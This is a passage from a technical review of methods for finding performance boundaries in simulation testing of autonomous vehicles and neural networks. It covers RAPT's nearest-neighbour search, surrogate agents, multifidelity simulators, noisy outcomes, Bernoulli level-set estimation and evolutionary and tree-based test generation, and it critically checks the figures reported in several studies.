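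RAPT also relies on importance when it matches scenarios into boundary pairs. It uses the weighted distance, so a pair may differ widely in weak parameters but must be close in strong ones. In one published pair, the start time and the order of the survey areas were the same, and the vehicle never came near most of the elements that differed, which left the timing of the transmission window to explain the change in behavior. With the shorter window, the vehicle gave up sooner on passing a barrier and left to transmit. This saved enough fuel to finish the mission objectives, but the vehicle then got stuck between the barriers and the no-go region, and finally drove through the no-go region to get home. The pair shows a connection between two parts of the mission that few testers would have guessed, although the diagnosis depends on how accurate the weights are.

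In this study, RAPT keeps a set percentage of the closest pairs for each boundary rather than applying a fixed distance threshold, so a pair can qualify without being close in any practical sense. Mullins gives the percentage as 20 in describing the method and 80 in describing the mission. At 80%, RAPT drops only the most distant fifth of the pairs.

### A conversion that does not add up

Mullins defends the 10% by converting a distance of 0.01 into real units, to show that small distances hide large changes. His figures are much larger than 1% of the ranges he gives:

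| Parameter | Mullins's figure for 0.01 | 1% of the stated range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | 1,636.8 seconds | 432 seconds | 3.8 |
| Transmission window | 783 seconds | 18 seconds | 43.5 |
| Barrier position, east-west | 152.5 metres | 8 metres | 19 |
| Minor obstacle position | 457 metres | 30 metres | 15 |

A single wrong range would not produce four different ratios. He may have converted weighted distances. If start time had a weight of 0.26, a weighted distance of 0.01 would correspond to 1,637 seconds. But the same reasoning gives the transmission window a weight of 0.02 and the minor obstacles 0.07, whereas he describes the window's timing as highly influential and the minor obstacles as weak. He also says he is converting normalised distance and doesn't mention weights. The table is best left out of any judgement of the gain. With the ranges he states, a normalised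 distance of 0.01 in start time is 432 seconds, a little over seven minutes.

### Level sets with hundreds of parameters

Threshold-based methods have a related problem. With many parameters, a Gaussian process's predictions are very uncertain almost everywhere, so the straddle rule gives nearly every candidate the same value and chooses almost at random. Ngo and colleagues observed this in their 2026 work on trust regions, using two test functions with 1,000 parameters, where the rule identified almost none of the points it was meant to find.

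Their method, TRLSE, keeps several small regions, each with its own Gaussian process. It moves each region to the point that the region's model predicts is closest to the threshold. A region grows if its scores plausibly fall on both sides of the threshold and shrinks if they don't. When a region becomes too small, TRLSE replaces it, using a straddle rule over the whole space to choose the new location. A second straddle rule chooses the remaining runs inside the regions. Replacing the global rule with random placement made the results significantly worse on problems with very many parameters.

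On eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters, TRLSE was at least as accurate as the competing methods in most cases. It took 4 minutes with 10 parameters, an hour with 124, and more than 16 hours with 200 parameters and 200 regions. Such computing times are acceptable when each simulation is a two-hour mission, but not when simulations take seconds.

The accuracy guarantee covers points outside the regions and assumes that the score is a random draw from a Gaussian process. The kernel settings also assume that the score is relatively simple for its number of parameters. TRLSE therefore suits missions whose score changes gradually, such as fuel reserve, but like other Gaussian-process methods, it has trouble with sudden jumps.

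### An imitation of the decision software

Mullins's other approach was to speed up runs by replacing the autonomy software with a neural network that imitates it, which he calls a surrogate agent. The surrogate agent makes the vehicle's decisions at every moment, whereas the surrogate models in earlier sections predict the result of a whole mission. The simulator still moves the vehicle through the mission and scores the outcome.

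The network receives the battery level, the directions and distances to the mission waypoint and the recovery point, and simulated sonar readings for every degree around the vehicle. It has two small hidden layers and returns a desired speed and heading. The test mission had one waypoint. Its seven parameters were the positions of three obstacles and the starting battery charge.

When trained only on recorded missions, the network matched at least 97.5% of the real software's individual commands but reached the same mission outcome in only 6% of scenarios. Most commands hold a straight course, and one wrong turn takes the vehicle into situations that the recordings don't contain. Mullins therefore used DAgger, an existing method in which the network steers the vehicle and the commands that the real software would have given at each point are added to the training data. His own version, Q-DAgger,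 keeps only the examples that the network predicted worst, which are mostly turns and other decisions.

| Training method | Same outcome as the real software | Average path error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded missions only | 6% | 525 metres | 6 h 12 min |
| DAgger | 85% | 70 metres | 7 h 41 min |
| Q-DAgger, 50th percentile | 84% | 61 metres | 2 h 32 min |
| Q-DAgger, 75th percentile | 81% | 87 metres | 2 h 12 min |

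Accuracy levelled off after 50 to 75 scenarios, though the full training used 250. The trained network made 100 decisions in 0.004 seconds, more than a hundred times faster than the underwater vehicle's software, which took 0.49 seconds.

Mullins ran both agents on the same 5,000 Sobol scenarios to compare their boundaries. Of the network's boundary regions, 86.8% matched those of the real software, and the distance from a scenario to the boundary differed by 0.0096 on average. But with seven parameters, 5,000 evenly spread scenarios are typically more than 0.2 apart, so a boundary could shift noticeably between two scenarios without changing either measured distance. The 0.0096 average therefore shows agreement only at a coarse scale. About 95% of the scenarios where the network got the outcome wrong were near its boundaries, so a tester knows where to rerun the real software.

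The network had the most difficulty with missions that the real software abandoned early to return safely. This weakness matters because testers care a lot about the decision to turn back. The network also collided slightly more often.

Mullins proposes training the network on 50 to 100 runs of the real software, searching for boundaries with 6,000 runs of the network, and checking the results with another 100 real runs. He tested the network's accuracy but not the whole sequence. The time saved would also depend on the simulator. If the decision software takes 60% of a run's computing time, even a network that ran instantly would make the run only 2.5 times faster. The method also needs more access than a black-box search, because the tester has to intercept the software's inputs and commands throughout the mission.

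### Mixing cheap and costly simulators

Testers can also keep the real software and run it in a faster simulator for part of the work. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) review ways to combine models of different speed and accuracy in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*. They stress that a fast model can be useful despite a systematic error, as long as its results rise and fall with those of the slow model.

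The control variates method uses a fast simulator to correct an estimate from a slow one. Suppose 12 of 100 scenarios fail in the slow simulator and 15 of the same 100 fail in the fast one. The tester then runs 10,000 scenarios in the fast simulator, including those 100, and 12% fail. The first 100 were evidently harder than usual, as measured by the fast simulator, so the tester lowers the slow simulator's estimate by the 3-point difference, from 12% to 9%. The correction averages zero over repeated samples, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the fast simulator is wrong. The estimate's variance falls only if the same scenarios tend to fail in both simulators.

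That corrects a failure rate, but a boundary map needs the right outcome for each scenario. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, train a classifier to predict whether two simulators will agree on a scenario. They ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator to train it. During the search, a scenario goes to the cheap simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and to the costly one otherwise. They tested two driving systems in three situations, with a genetic algorithm generating the scenarios. In the table, each entry gives confirmed failures out of scenarios tested, averaged over six searches with the same time budget:

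| Situation | Cheap simulator only | Costly simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 of 663 | 76 of 360 | 247 of 410 |
| Car cutting in | 0 of 613 | 129 of 320 | 177 of 305 |
| Highway lane change | 6 of 273 | 16 of 70 | 44 of 118 |

SimFusion also found more kinds of failure, covering 88% to 100% of the clusters the team identified, compared with 60% to 83% for the slow simulator alone. Speed cannot explain all of this, because in the cutting-in situation SimFusion tested fewer scenarios than the slow simulator alone and still found more failures. The fast simulator's results probably also changed which scenarios the genetic algorithm bred from.

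Sorokin and colleagues' comparison suggests that the learned classifier accounts for the smaller part of SimFusion's gains, although they credit it for them. SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random was only 17% on one driving system and 22% on the other. On the lane change, SimFusion found 44 failures. Finding 22% fewer would still leave about 34, roughly twice as many as the slow simulator found alone.

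The fast simulators agreed with the slow ones in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but almost entirely on passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. According to the paper, the fast simulators mostly missed failures, but its precision and recall figures imply that they more often raised false alarms. Those figures also reproduce the two agreement rates with the driving systems swapped, so it is uncertain which kind of error was more common. A separate check showed more clearly that the fast simulators missed some failures. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the slow one for the pedestrian crossing and 16% for the lane change.

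A boundary search would probably save less than this. It sends most of its runs to dangerous situations, which is mainly where the simulators disagreed, and SimFusion already sent between 46% and 72% of its scenarios to the slower simulator. Wrong passes would also do more harm. A tester looking for failures misses only one failure for each wrong pass, but in NNDV's rule a wrong pass makes neighbours appear to have the same outcome, so the search moves away from a real boundary.

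## Boundaries when repeated runs disagree

The definitions so far assume that a scenario always produces the same scores. With a real vehicle, the same scenario can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because sensors make errors, the current pushes the vehicle unpredictably, and some planning software draws random numbers. Before the 2017 field tests, the RAPT team added random variation in the vehicle's motion and in the current to its simulator. It also added drift in the inertial navigation system, which estimates the vehicle's underwater position from its measured movements.

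### From a line to a band

Mullins gives the example of an underwater vehicle that must place a sensor within 50 metres of a target. The placement error grows with the current but also varies at random from run to run. As the current increases from 3 to 7 m/s, the probability of failure rises from 0 to 1. Between those speeds, the vehicle can either succeed or fail, and Mullins calls this a "fuzzy" boundary.

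To get a definite boundary back, the tester can describe each scenario by its success probability $q(X)$ and choose a level $\theta$, such as 90%. The boundary is then the set of scenarios where $q(X) = \theta$. If the error has mean $m(X)$ and normal noise with standard deviation $\tau$, and the limit is $t$, then

$$q(X) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - m(X)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the mean error is 50 metres at 5 m/s and grows by 10 metres for each extra metre per second, with $\tau$ = 10 metres. The 50% boundary lies at 5 m/s, the 90% boundary at 3.7 m/s and the 99% boundary at 2.7 m/s. Halving the noise halves the distance between them, and so does doubling the slope of the mean. (A constant difference between live and simulated behaviour, or execution bias, would shift the whole band without widening it.)

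Boundary pairs also become less reliable. Two neighbouring scenarios that each succeed 80% of the time will have different outcomes 32% of the time if each is run once. RAPT can then report them as a boundary pair even though the vehicle's behaviour doesn't change between them.

### RAPT's noise experiments

Mullins generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each of them ten times to see how the randomness affected the underwater mission. Five parameters varied: the start time and the latitude and longitude of one obstacle and one no-go area. The vehicle had to explore two survey areas, made small to raise the difficulty, and return to the recovery point. It could detect obstacles with its sonar but had to rely on its position estimate to avoid the no-go area and find the survey areas.

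Three runs of one scenario each ended in a different performance mode: total success, safety success only and mission success only. The routes were broadly similar, but position error, which the planning software did not allow for, carried the vehicle into the no-go area in one run and past a survey area in another. Ten runs are enough to show that a scenario lies in the band, but they give only a rough estimate of its success probability $q$. If five of ten succeed, the 95% interval for $q$ is about 19% to 81%.

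Mullins measured the effect on the search with Plates2D, the two-parameter patchwork function from the earlier trials. He gave each scenario a probability of returning the wrong mode, which was 50% on a boundary and fell with distance from it. He varied the standard deviation $\sigma$ of this fall-off, which sets the width of the band, from 0 to 0.4 of a parameter's range.

NNDV, RAPT's nearest-neighbour search, still sampled the right areas when the band was narrow and found tighter boundaries than a Sobol design. Its advantage shrank as the band widened, and at $\sigma$ = 0.35 it spread its runs as evenly as the Sobol design. By then the bands overlapped and covered the whole space, so neighbours disagreed about equally often everywhere and only NNDV's preference for filling gaps still guided its sampling. Mullins considers the even spread appropriate because there was no structure left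 to exploit.

The published accounts disagree on two details. The printed formula divides the squared distance by $2\sigma$, whereas a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ needs $2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma$ = 0.1, the printed formula would give a scenario 0.1 from a boundary a 48% chance of the wrong mode, leaving a search almost no usable information. The usual formula gives 30% at $\sigma$ = 0.1 and 48% at $\sigma$ = 0.35, which matches the results better. Mullins counts a run as near a boundary if it lies within 0.1 of it, while Mullins and colleagues give 0.01 in 2019. The larger figure is more likely, because the article's precision plot is marked from 10% to 80% and the Sobol design scored only 6.4% at the 0.01 tolerance in the tests without noise. The experiment therefore shows that the search stays in roughly the right area, but gives little evidence of how precisely it locates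 the boundary.

### Why scattered errors are harder

In a second test on Plates2D, every scenario had the same chance of returning the wrong mode. As that error rate rose from 0 to 10%, the search's performance dropped steeply, although it still beat the Sobol design.

When the boundary is wide, surprising outcomes occur around the true boundary, so a search that follows them samples the right region. Scattered errors occur throughout the space. At an error rate of 5%, there is a 23% chance that at least one of a proposal's five nearest runs has the wrong mode. If the true boundary strip takes up 5% of the space, false alarms cover another 21%, about four times the area of the real signals. Because NNDV favours gaps, it ranks false alarms in thinly sampled areas especially high. Extra runs there don't fix this, because one in twenty produces a new false alarm.

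Stray failures also create false boundary pairs. A stray failure deep inside a safe region has successful neighbours as close as those of any real boundary case, so ranking pairs by distance does not remove it.

A tester could check each isolated failure by rerunning the scenario twice. At a 5% error rate, a scenario that failed by chance would fail both reruns only 0.25% of the time, whereas one in a region of consistent failure would fail every time. RAPT's search does not include this check and, as Mullins acknowledges, treats any area of high variance as a boundary.

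Testers should still keep the stray failures. A vehicle that fails 5% of the time under all conditions has a serious fault that no boundary will show. If the simulator records the random numbers used in each run, an engineer can replay a failure exactly and look for the cause.

### Scenario 35775

Scenario 35775, one of the 40,000, convinced Mullins that success scores alone could miss performance boundaries. The vehicle had an even chance of returning home safely or hitting an obstacle on the way back. In some runs the software estimated that there was enough fuel to continue the mission, and in others that there wasn't, so the vehicle turned back early. Small errors in the position estimate were enough to change the decision.

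No obstacles lay between the launch point and the first survey area, so Mullins suspected the current and plotted the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area against the start time. The distance jumped for starts between 2 and 3 a.m., when the simulated tide peaked, because the vehicle was turning back. At other times the vehicle nearly always reached the area, or missed it narrowly because of navigation error.

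The yes-or-no score for mission success varied less at Scenario 35775 than in other parts of the space, while the variance of the distance spiked there. As an invented example, suppose half the runs turn back 400 metres short of the survey area, and half of those that continue complete the mission. The success probability is 25%, so the variance of the score, $q(1-q)$, is 0.19. In a scenario where the vehicle always continues and succeeds half the time, the variance is higher, at 0.25, although the software always makes the same decision. With 20 metres of navigation error, however, the standard deviation of the distance is about 200 metres in the first scenario and 20 in the second.

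However, a variance can't show that there were two separate behaviours. In the first scenario, a Gaussian process with normal noise would predict a mean distance of about 200 metres, although no run ends at that distance. With enough repeats, plotting them individually would show two clumps. Ten runs would have a 35% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time.

Mullins and colleagues tested the idea further by increasing the navigation drift from 0 to 1 m/s. The boundaries between success and failure spread until they covered the whole test space, and a classification tree trained to separate the two sides did no better than chance. Boundaries based on the distances to the waypoint and the recovery point did not move, even when the vehicle consistently missed its target. The highest drift rate is extreme, since the position estimate would be 3 km out after 50 minutes, but the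 result still separates unreliable navigation from a change of decision, two faults that a success score mixes together. A tester needs both kinds of boundary, because a stable distance boundary does not mean that the vehicle can do its job.

Mullins suggests using distances to guide the search itself, but his evidence comes from analysing completed runs. Guiding the search by many scores at once would also make it less effective, as his eight-parameter test showed.

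### Repeating a scenario or trying a new one

The study ran each of its 40,000 scenarios ten times to see how outcomes varied within a scenario. The same 400,000 runs could instead have covered 400,000 scenarios once each, spaced about 37% closer together.

Lyu and Ludkovski (2020), in *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates*, use a formula that shows what repeats achieve for a numerical score. If the model's variance at a scenario is $s^2$ and a single run has noise variance $\tau^2$, then after $r$ runs there the variance is

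$$s_r^2 = s^2\,\frac{\tau^2/r}{\tau^2/r + s^2}.$$

Take a distance score with $s$ = 20 metres and $\tau$ = 40 metres:

| Runs at the scenario | Standard deviation left | Variance removed by the last run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 m | |
| 1 | 17.9 m | 80 m² |
| 2 | 16.3 m | 53 m² |
| 4 | 14.1 m | 29 m² |
| 16 | 8.9 m | 4 m² |

If another scenario is just as uncertain and equally close to the threshold, a run there removes 80 m² of variance, more than even the first repeat does.

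Repeating a run can still be the better choice when noise differs across the space. *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) shows this with five inputs that have already been run and two possible noise patterns, which match at those inputs and differ only in the gaps between them. The run that most improves the model overall is a repeat of an old input under one pattern and a new input under the other. A run at a very noisy new input may improve the model less than another run at a quieter input nearby.

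Repeats also save computing time. A Gaussian process can use the average of the repeats as one data point without losing accuracy, so its computing time depends on the number of distinct scenarios. Lyu and Ludkovski reduced about 100,000 simulations to a few hundred distinct inputs in this way. One of their rules divides the expected gain from a set of repeats by the total time required, including simulation and refitting the model. When simulations are slow, the rule leads to fewer repeats and more new inputs.

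Autonomous vehicle missions are slow to simulate, so most runs should go to new scenarios near the band. Repeats are worthwhile where a single result contradicts all its neighbours or the tester suspects that the same scenario can produce two behaviours.

### Level sets of success-or-failure data

When a scenario's success probability is near 50%, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 384 runs. A surrogate model reduces this number by pooling results from neighbouring scenarios. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) developed search rules for cases where each run either succeeds or fails. They were studying human perception, where a participant either detects a faint image or doesn't, but they also suggest uses in robotics, such as finding the controller settings with which a robot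 will probably get over an obstacle.

Their model gives every scenario a hidden score $f(X)$, described by a Gaussian process, and sets $q(X) = \Phi(f(X))$. Each run shows only success or failure. For each candidate, the program calculates how a success or a failure would change its estimate of which scenarios lie above the chosen level, and weights the two results by their predicted probabilities. Letham and colleagues derived exact formulas for this calculation, so choosing a run generally takes less than a second.

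The most important difference among the rules was whether they considered a run's effect on the whole space or only at the point itself. With many parameters, the rules that considered the whole space did best. The straddle rule was among the best in a test with two parameters, but with eight it did worse than a Sobol sequence, as did the local look-ahead rules, which considered only the point itself. At a success probability of 75%, a single yes-or-no result has a standard deviation of 0.43, almost as large as the range of success probabilities in these tests (0.5 to 1), so uncertainty at the edges of the space never fell far enough for the local rules to move on. In a six-parameter test, one local rule placed 99% of its runs near an edge, compared with 47% for the Sobol sequence.

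These results cast some doubt on RAPT's noise tests, which used a function of only two parameters. NNDV may have the same weakness, because scenarios near an edge tend to lie farther from their neighbours. Letham and colleagues recommend including random or quasi-random sampling in every comparison.

The choice of level also affects how many runs are needed. Under their model, a run at a scenario with 50% success gives about nine times as much information about the hidden score as a run at 99%. A tester who wants the 99% boundary must either do many more runs or rely on the assumed curve to extrapolate from the middle of the band. If failures also occur at random in 5% of runs everywhere, no scenario reaches 99%, so the extrapolated boundary does not exist.

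*Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by adding what the tester already knows. In its perception tests, a participant shown two identical images must guess, so the probability of a correct answer is 50%. For a vehicle, the equivalent might be certain failure with an empty battery. On three artificial functions, adding this knowledge located the boundary better than adding made-up successes and failures at the same points. Very strict constraints didn't necessarily help, because the model then adapted slowly to new results. The extended method can also combine numerical scores with yes-or-no results, but it assumes that one hidden function drives both. Scenario 35775 would violate that assumption, because the distance changed sharply there and the success score did not.

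Other work separates the width of the band from the scattered errors. *ALINE* (2025) and *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) test their methods on a standard model of perception with four parameters: a threshold, a slope, a guess rate and a lapse rate. For a vehicle, the threshold would be the centre of the band and the slope would set its width. The lapse rate would be the chance of failing under easy conditions, and the guess rate the chance of succeeding under hopeless ones. The 2026 experiment varies only stimulus strength, so the model would need extending before it could map a mission with thirteen parameters.

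When *ALINE* targets the threshold and slope, it concentrates its trials near the estimated threshold, much as a boundary search would. Success and failure are both common there, so those trials provide little information about the lapse rate, which is how often a vehicle fails for no apparent reason. To measure that rate, a tester has to make runs far from any boundary, where the vehicle should succeed every time.

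## Evolutionary, classifier-based and tree searches for boundaries

RAPT's search places new runs where the results of completed runs differ, and the threshold rules place them where a predicted score lies near a pass mark. Researchers who test driving software and neural networks mostly use other searches, from evolutionary computing, machine learning and robot motion planning. Some of these trace the boundary between passing and failing, while others collect failures without recording how far away the nearest safe scenario is.

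### Evolving pairs of inputs

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate tests, changes them at random, and retains those that do best on one or more fitness functions. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that evolves pairs of similar inputs, looking for pairs in which the system handles one input correctly and the other incorrectly, much like RAPT's boundary pairs. Riccio and Tonella tried it on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits and on a simulated car steered by a neural network.

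The tester provides seeds, which are inputs the system handles correctly, and a way to change them realistically. A seed road is a smooth curve through ten control points, so moving a point gives a new road. The tester also provides a score $e$ that is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. For the car, $e$ is the smallest distance between the car's centre and the edge of its lane, and turns negative when the car leaves the lane.

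DeepJanus makes its first pairs by copying each seed and changing one copy. In every generation, it selects promising pairs, changes one member of each, runs the system on the new inputs and keeps the best of the old and new pairs. It also replaces some of the weakest with fresh pairs, made from seeds that haven't yet led to the boundary. Two functions rank a pair with members $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$f_1 = s - k\,|m_1 - m_2|, \qquad f_2 = \begin{cases} e(m_1)\,e(m_2) & \text{if positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

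The search minimises $f_2$, which moves pairs towards the boundary. Suppose the car stays 0.5 metres inside its lane on one road and 0.2 metres inside on the other, so $f_2$ is their product, 0.10. If a sharper bend on the second road puts the car 0.1 metres outside the lane, the product is negative and $f_2$ drops to −1. The product is positive again if the car leaves the lane on both roads, so the search moves those pairs back towards the boundary.

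All pairs that straddle the boundary have the same $f_2$, so $f_1$ decides between them. The search maximises $f_1 = s - kd$, where $s$ is the distance to the nearest pair in an archive of boundary pairs and $d$ is the distance between the pair's two members. Riccio and Tonella set $k$ to 0.01 for roads, so novelty counts far more than closeness, and a pair whose roads are 20 units apart loses only 0.2 from $f_1$. The archive does more to keep the members of a pair close together, because when a new pair lies within a set distance of an archived one, only the pair with the closer members stays.

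A driving search used 12 pairs and 100 generations, or roughly 1,200 simulated drives. DeepJanus traces the boundary by returning a set of pairs spread along it. However, it depends on a score that changes gradually. With a yes-or-no outcome scored +1 or −1, $f_2$ is 1 for every pair that lies entirely on one side, and nothing guides the search until a random change crosses the boundary. DeepJanus also handles only one transition at a time. To find where an underwater vehicle switches between finishing a survey and abandoning it, the tester would have to write a score that changes sign there and run a separate search.

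### What the evolved pairs reveal

Riccio and Tonella trained a good and a poor version of each network and checked whether the failures at the boundary were realistic. For roads, they used American design guidelines, which set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. Only 1 of the 142 failing roads for the good steering network met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for the poor one. The contrast was weaker for digits. People correctly read 69 of 90 images that the good classifier got wrong and 82 of 90 that the poor one got wrong, so most of the good classifier's failures were also on legible digits.

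They also measured the boundary's "radius", the average distance between the boundary inputs and a simple reference input, such as a straight road. In both systems, the radius was larger for the good version, but for the failing roads the difference (57.2 against 55.6) was not significant at the 5% level.

The radius is harder to interpret when the search method changes. On the digit classifiers, Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels directly. DLFuzz's failures had a smaller radius on the good classifier, 9.9 against 10.6 for DeepJanus, which they took to mean that it explored less of the boundary. But a smaller radius also means that DLFuzz found failures closer to the reference digit. Riccio and Tonella had treated a small radius as a weakness of the network when comparing networks, but here they treated it as a weakness of the tool. To separate the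 two effects, they would need to know where the boundary lies.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, tested the broader family of evolutionary searches that includes DeepJanus. With several fitness functions, such a search keeps the Pareto front, the tests that no other test beats on every function. They argue that this front is too thin to cover the failures, because with two functions it is a curve, while the failures usually fill an area.

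One study tried three searches on a digit classifier and an automated parking system with three parameters: the car's speed, a pedestrian's speed and the moment when the pedestrian starts to walk. It first ran a dense grid of tests to find failures, then measured the average distance from each failure on the grid to the nearest failure that a search had found. None of the searches beat random sampling. Adding the novelty measure and fresh seeds that DeepJanus uses closed about half the gap between the basic algorithm and random sampling.

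This measure would also penalise a perfect boundary search. If the failures fill a circle of radius $r$, and a search traces the whole edge but never samples the inside, failures lie $r/3$ on average from the nearest one found. About ten random failures inside the circle would give a similar average distance. The study is therefore strong evidence against using these algorithms to sample a whole failure region, but it is only weak evidence about how well DeepJanus traces an edge.

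### Learning the boundary with a classifier

A classifier trained on completed runs estimates the boundary directly, as the surface where a pass and a failure are equally likely. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea of a performance boundary, taken from the RAPT team's 2018 article, to a car that meets slow traffic on a bend. Its model is a Gaussian process for pass-or-fail results, like the later model by Letham and colleagues. Because the inputs include the width of the car's radar beam as well as the car's speed and the speed of the vehicle ahead, one map covers several possible designs of the car.

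Batsch and colleagues simulated 100 or 1,000 scenarios, sampled either at random or with a Latin hypercube, and held back a tenth for testing. With 100 random runs, the classifier got all 10 test scenarios right, but a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time would still do so about once in 18 attempts. The two boundaries estimated from 100 runs differed by up to 4.5 units, in a mixture of km/h and degrees, and the two from 1,000 runs by up to 1.25. The estimates were therefore converging, but the study had no true boundary to check them against.

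In one of their examples, the closest pair of runs on opposite sides of the boundary differed by less than 0.5 km/h in both speeds and by two degrees in beam width. The car with the narrower beam crashed, so an engineer could reasonably suspect that the radar did not cover enough of the bend.

Batsch and colleagues fixed all their runs in advance and left adaptive sampling for later work. They objected to nearest-neighbour methods because predictions from neighbours are unreliable close to a boundary. That objection matters less for RAPT's NNDV rule, which doesn't need the neighbours to predict the outcome correctly.

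Other teams use a classifier to steer the search towards failures rather than towards the boundary. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes NSGAII-DT, which trains a decision tree to predict which regions of the scenario space are likely to contain many or severe failures. It then runs an evolutionary search inside those regions and repeats both steps. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) uses a support vector machine, which places the dividing surface as far as possible from the nearest runs of each class. A tester could extract the edges of the tree's regions or the dividing surface as a rough estimate of the boundary, but neither search is designed to make that estimate accurate.

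*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) is closer to RAPT's approach. It divides the scenario space into subspaces and gives extra value to any that contain both safe and hazardous runs, with more value where the boundary is under-explored. Unlike NNDV, it randomly ignores this extra value some of the time to avoid concentrating runs in a few subspaces. The search stops when a separately trained model predicts outcomes well enough, rather than only when the budget runs out. Because it aims to collect hazardous scenarios along the boundary, it maps the boundary mainly from the failing side.

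### Filling a grid of behaviour types

A search can also aim for variety by sorting tests into a grid and keeping one per cell. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) does this for the same two kinds of system that DeepJanus tested. The grid's axes are features people can interpret, such as the boldness of a digit or the number of turns in a road.

The program repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, changes the test in it, runs the new test and finds its cell. The new test goes into that cell if it is empty or if the test already there came less close to failure. Random selection does not favour the worst failures, so the program keeps searching the whole grid. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that it covered the feature space widely, while existing tools missed parts of it and found failures only in a narrow region.

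Each cell in the finished grid keeps only its worst test, so a cell with one failure in a thousand tests looks the same as a cell where every test fails. The edge between failing cells and cells with only near misses therefore separates conditions where the search has found a failure from conditions where it hasn't yet, and finding one more failure can move it. A tester who wants the performance boundary would have to search again inside the failing cells.

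The axes also have to measure what people think they measure. Zohdinasab and colleagues asked assessors to rate existing tests and compared the ratings with candidate formulas. The formula for breaks in a digit's line correlated with the ratings at 0.90, but the one for smoothness correlated at only 0.05, so a grid built on the smoothness formula would not sort digits by smoothness as the assessors judged it.

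### Growing a tree of possible races

All the searches so far choose a scenario and run it to the end. A rapidly exploring random tree, a method from robot path planning, branches partway through a run. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) used one to find crashes between two simulated race cars. The start was always the same, and the tester varied only the opponent's speed, making it 20% slower or 20% faster every second. Forty seconds of racing allow about a trillion sequences of these changes.

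The tree search describes each moment of a race by two numbers, the share of the track that the tested car has completed and the opponent's lead. One cycle has four steps:

1. The program picks a random point in this two-dimensional space, with the cars no more than 5% of the track apart.
2. It finds the closest moment that any earlier branch has reached.
3. It reloads the simulator at that moment and runs one second with the slower opponent and one second with the faster one.
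4. It adds both results to the tree.

Bak and colleagues compared this with a random search that made the same speed changes but restarted from the beginning after each crash or lap. Each method got 2,000 seconds of simulated time, and they averaged the results over ten searches for each of five driving programs. To avoid counting the same crash twice, they grouped crashes by track location and counted each group, and each isolated crash, once.

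| Driving program | Crashes, random | Crashes, tree | Distinct crashes, random | Distinct crashes, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane switcher | 83.4 | 254.0 | 27.9 | 30.7 |
| Gap follower | 65.6 | 176.8 | 26.4 | 46.9 |
| Disparity extender | 73.4 | 342.5 | 12.4 | 26.8 |
| Frenet planner | 201.4 | 423.3 | 23.3 | 69.3 |
| Graph planner | 23.8 | 33.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

The total number of crashes overstates the benefit of the tree search. For the lane switcher, the tree search found three times as many crashes but only 10% more distinct ones, which is within the spread between searches. The largest gain was in the second half of the track, which the random search seldom reached with the cars close together. For the Frenet planner, the tree search found 219 crashes there and the random search found 2.

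The programs that crashed least also overtook least, so a low crash count can result from overly cautious driving. Searches guided by distance to failure have a similar problem. Bak and colleagues point out that good racing software always drives near the edge of the track, so this distance would be small almost everywhere.

As published, the method only collects failures, but the tree also contains some boundary information. If two branches start from the same moment and only one crashes, they differ by a single second of the opponent's driving. That is a closer match than most of RAPT's pairs with eighteen parameters. The crash may only be delayed in the other branch, though, so a tester would have to continue that branch to the end of the race before calling it a pass. Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, aim a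 tree search at the boundary, using a cost function that favours near misses and collisions that the vehicle could almost have avoided.

Branching requires a simulator that can save and restore its complete state, including the memory of the software under test. The racing simulator could do this, but proprietary underwater software might not allow it.

### Comparisons on equal budgets

*DreamTest* (2026) compares ways to test agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its method predicts failures with a world model, a neural network that imitates how the environment responds, and confirms them in the real simulator. Every method could confirm up to 50 tests per search. *DreamTest* generally covered more types of failure than the other methods across three search algorithms and three environments.

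The exception was a simulated driving task with a genetic algorithm, where *DreamTest* found 3.8 new failures per search, which fell into about one cluster of similar behaviour. With a ranking method instead of the genetic algorithm, the same group of models found 12.2 failures in 4.8 clusters. The predictions were so consistent that the genetic algorithm stayed in one region and reproduced the same crash, whereas with less accurate models it drifted away. A better surrogate can therefore make a search less diverse if nothing else rewards variety.

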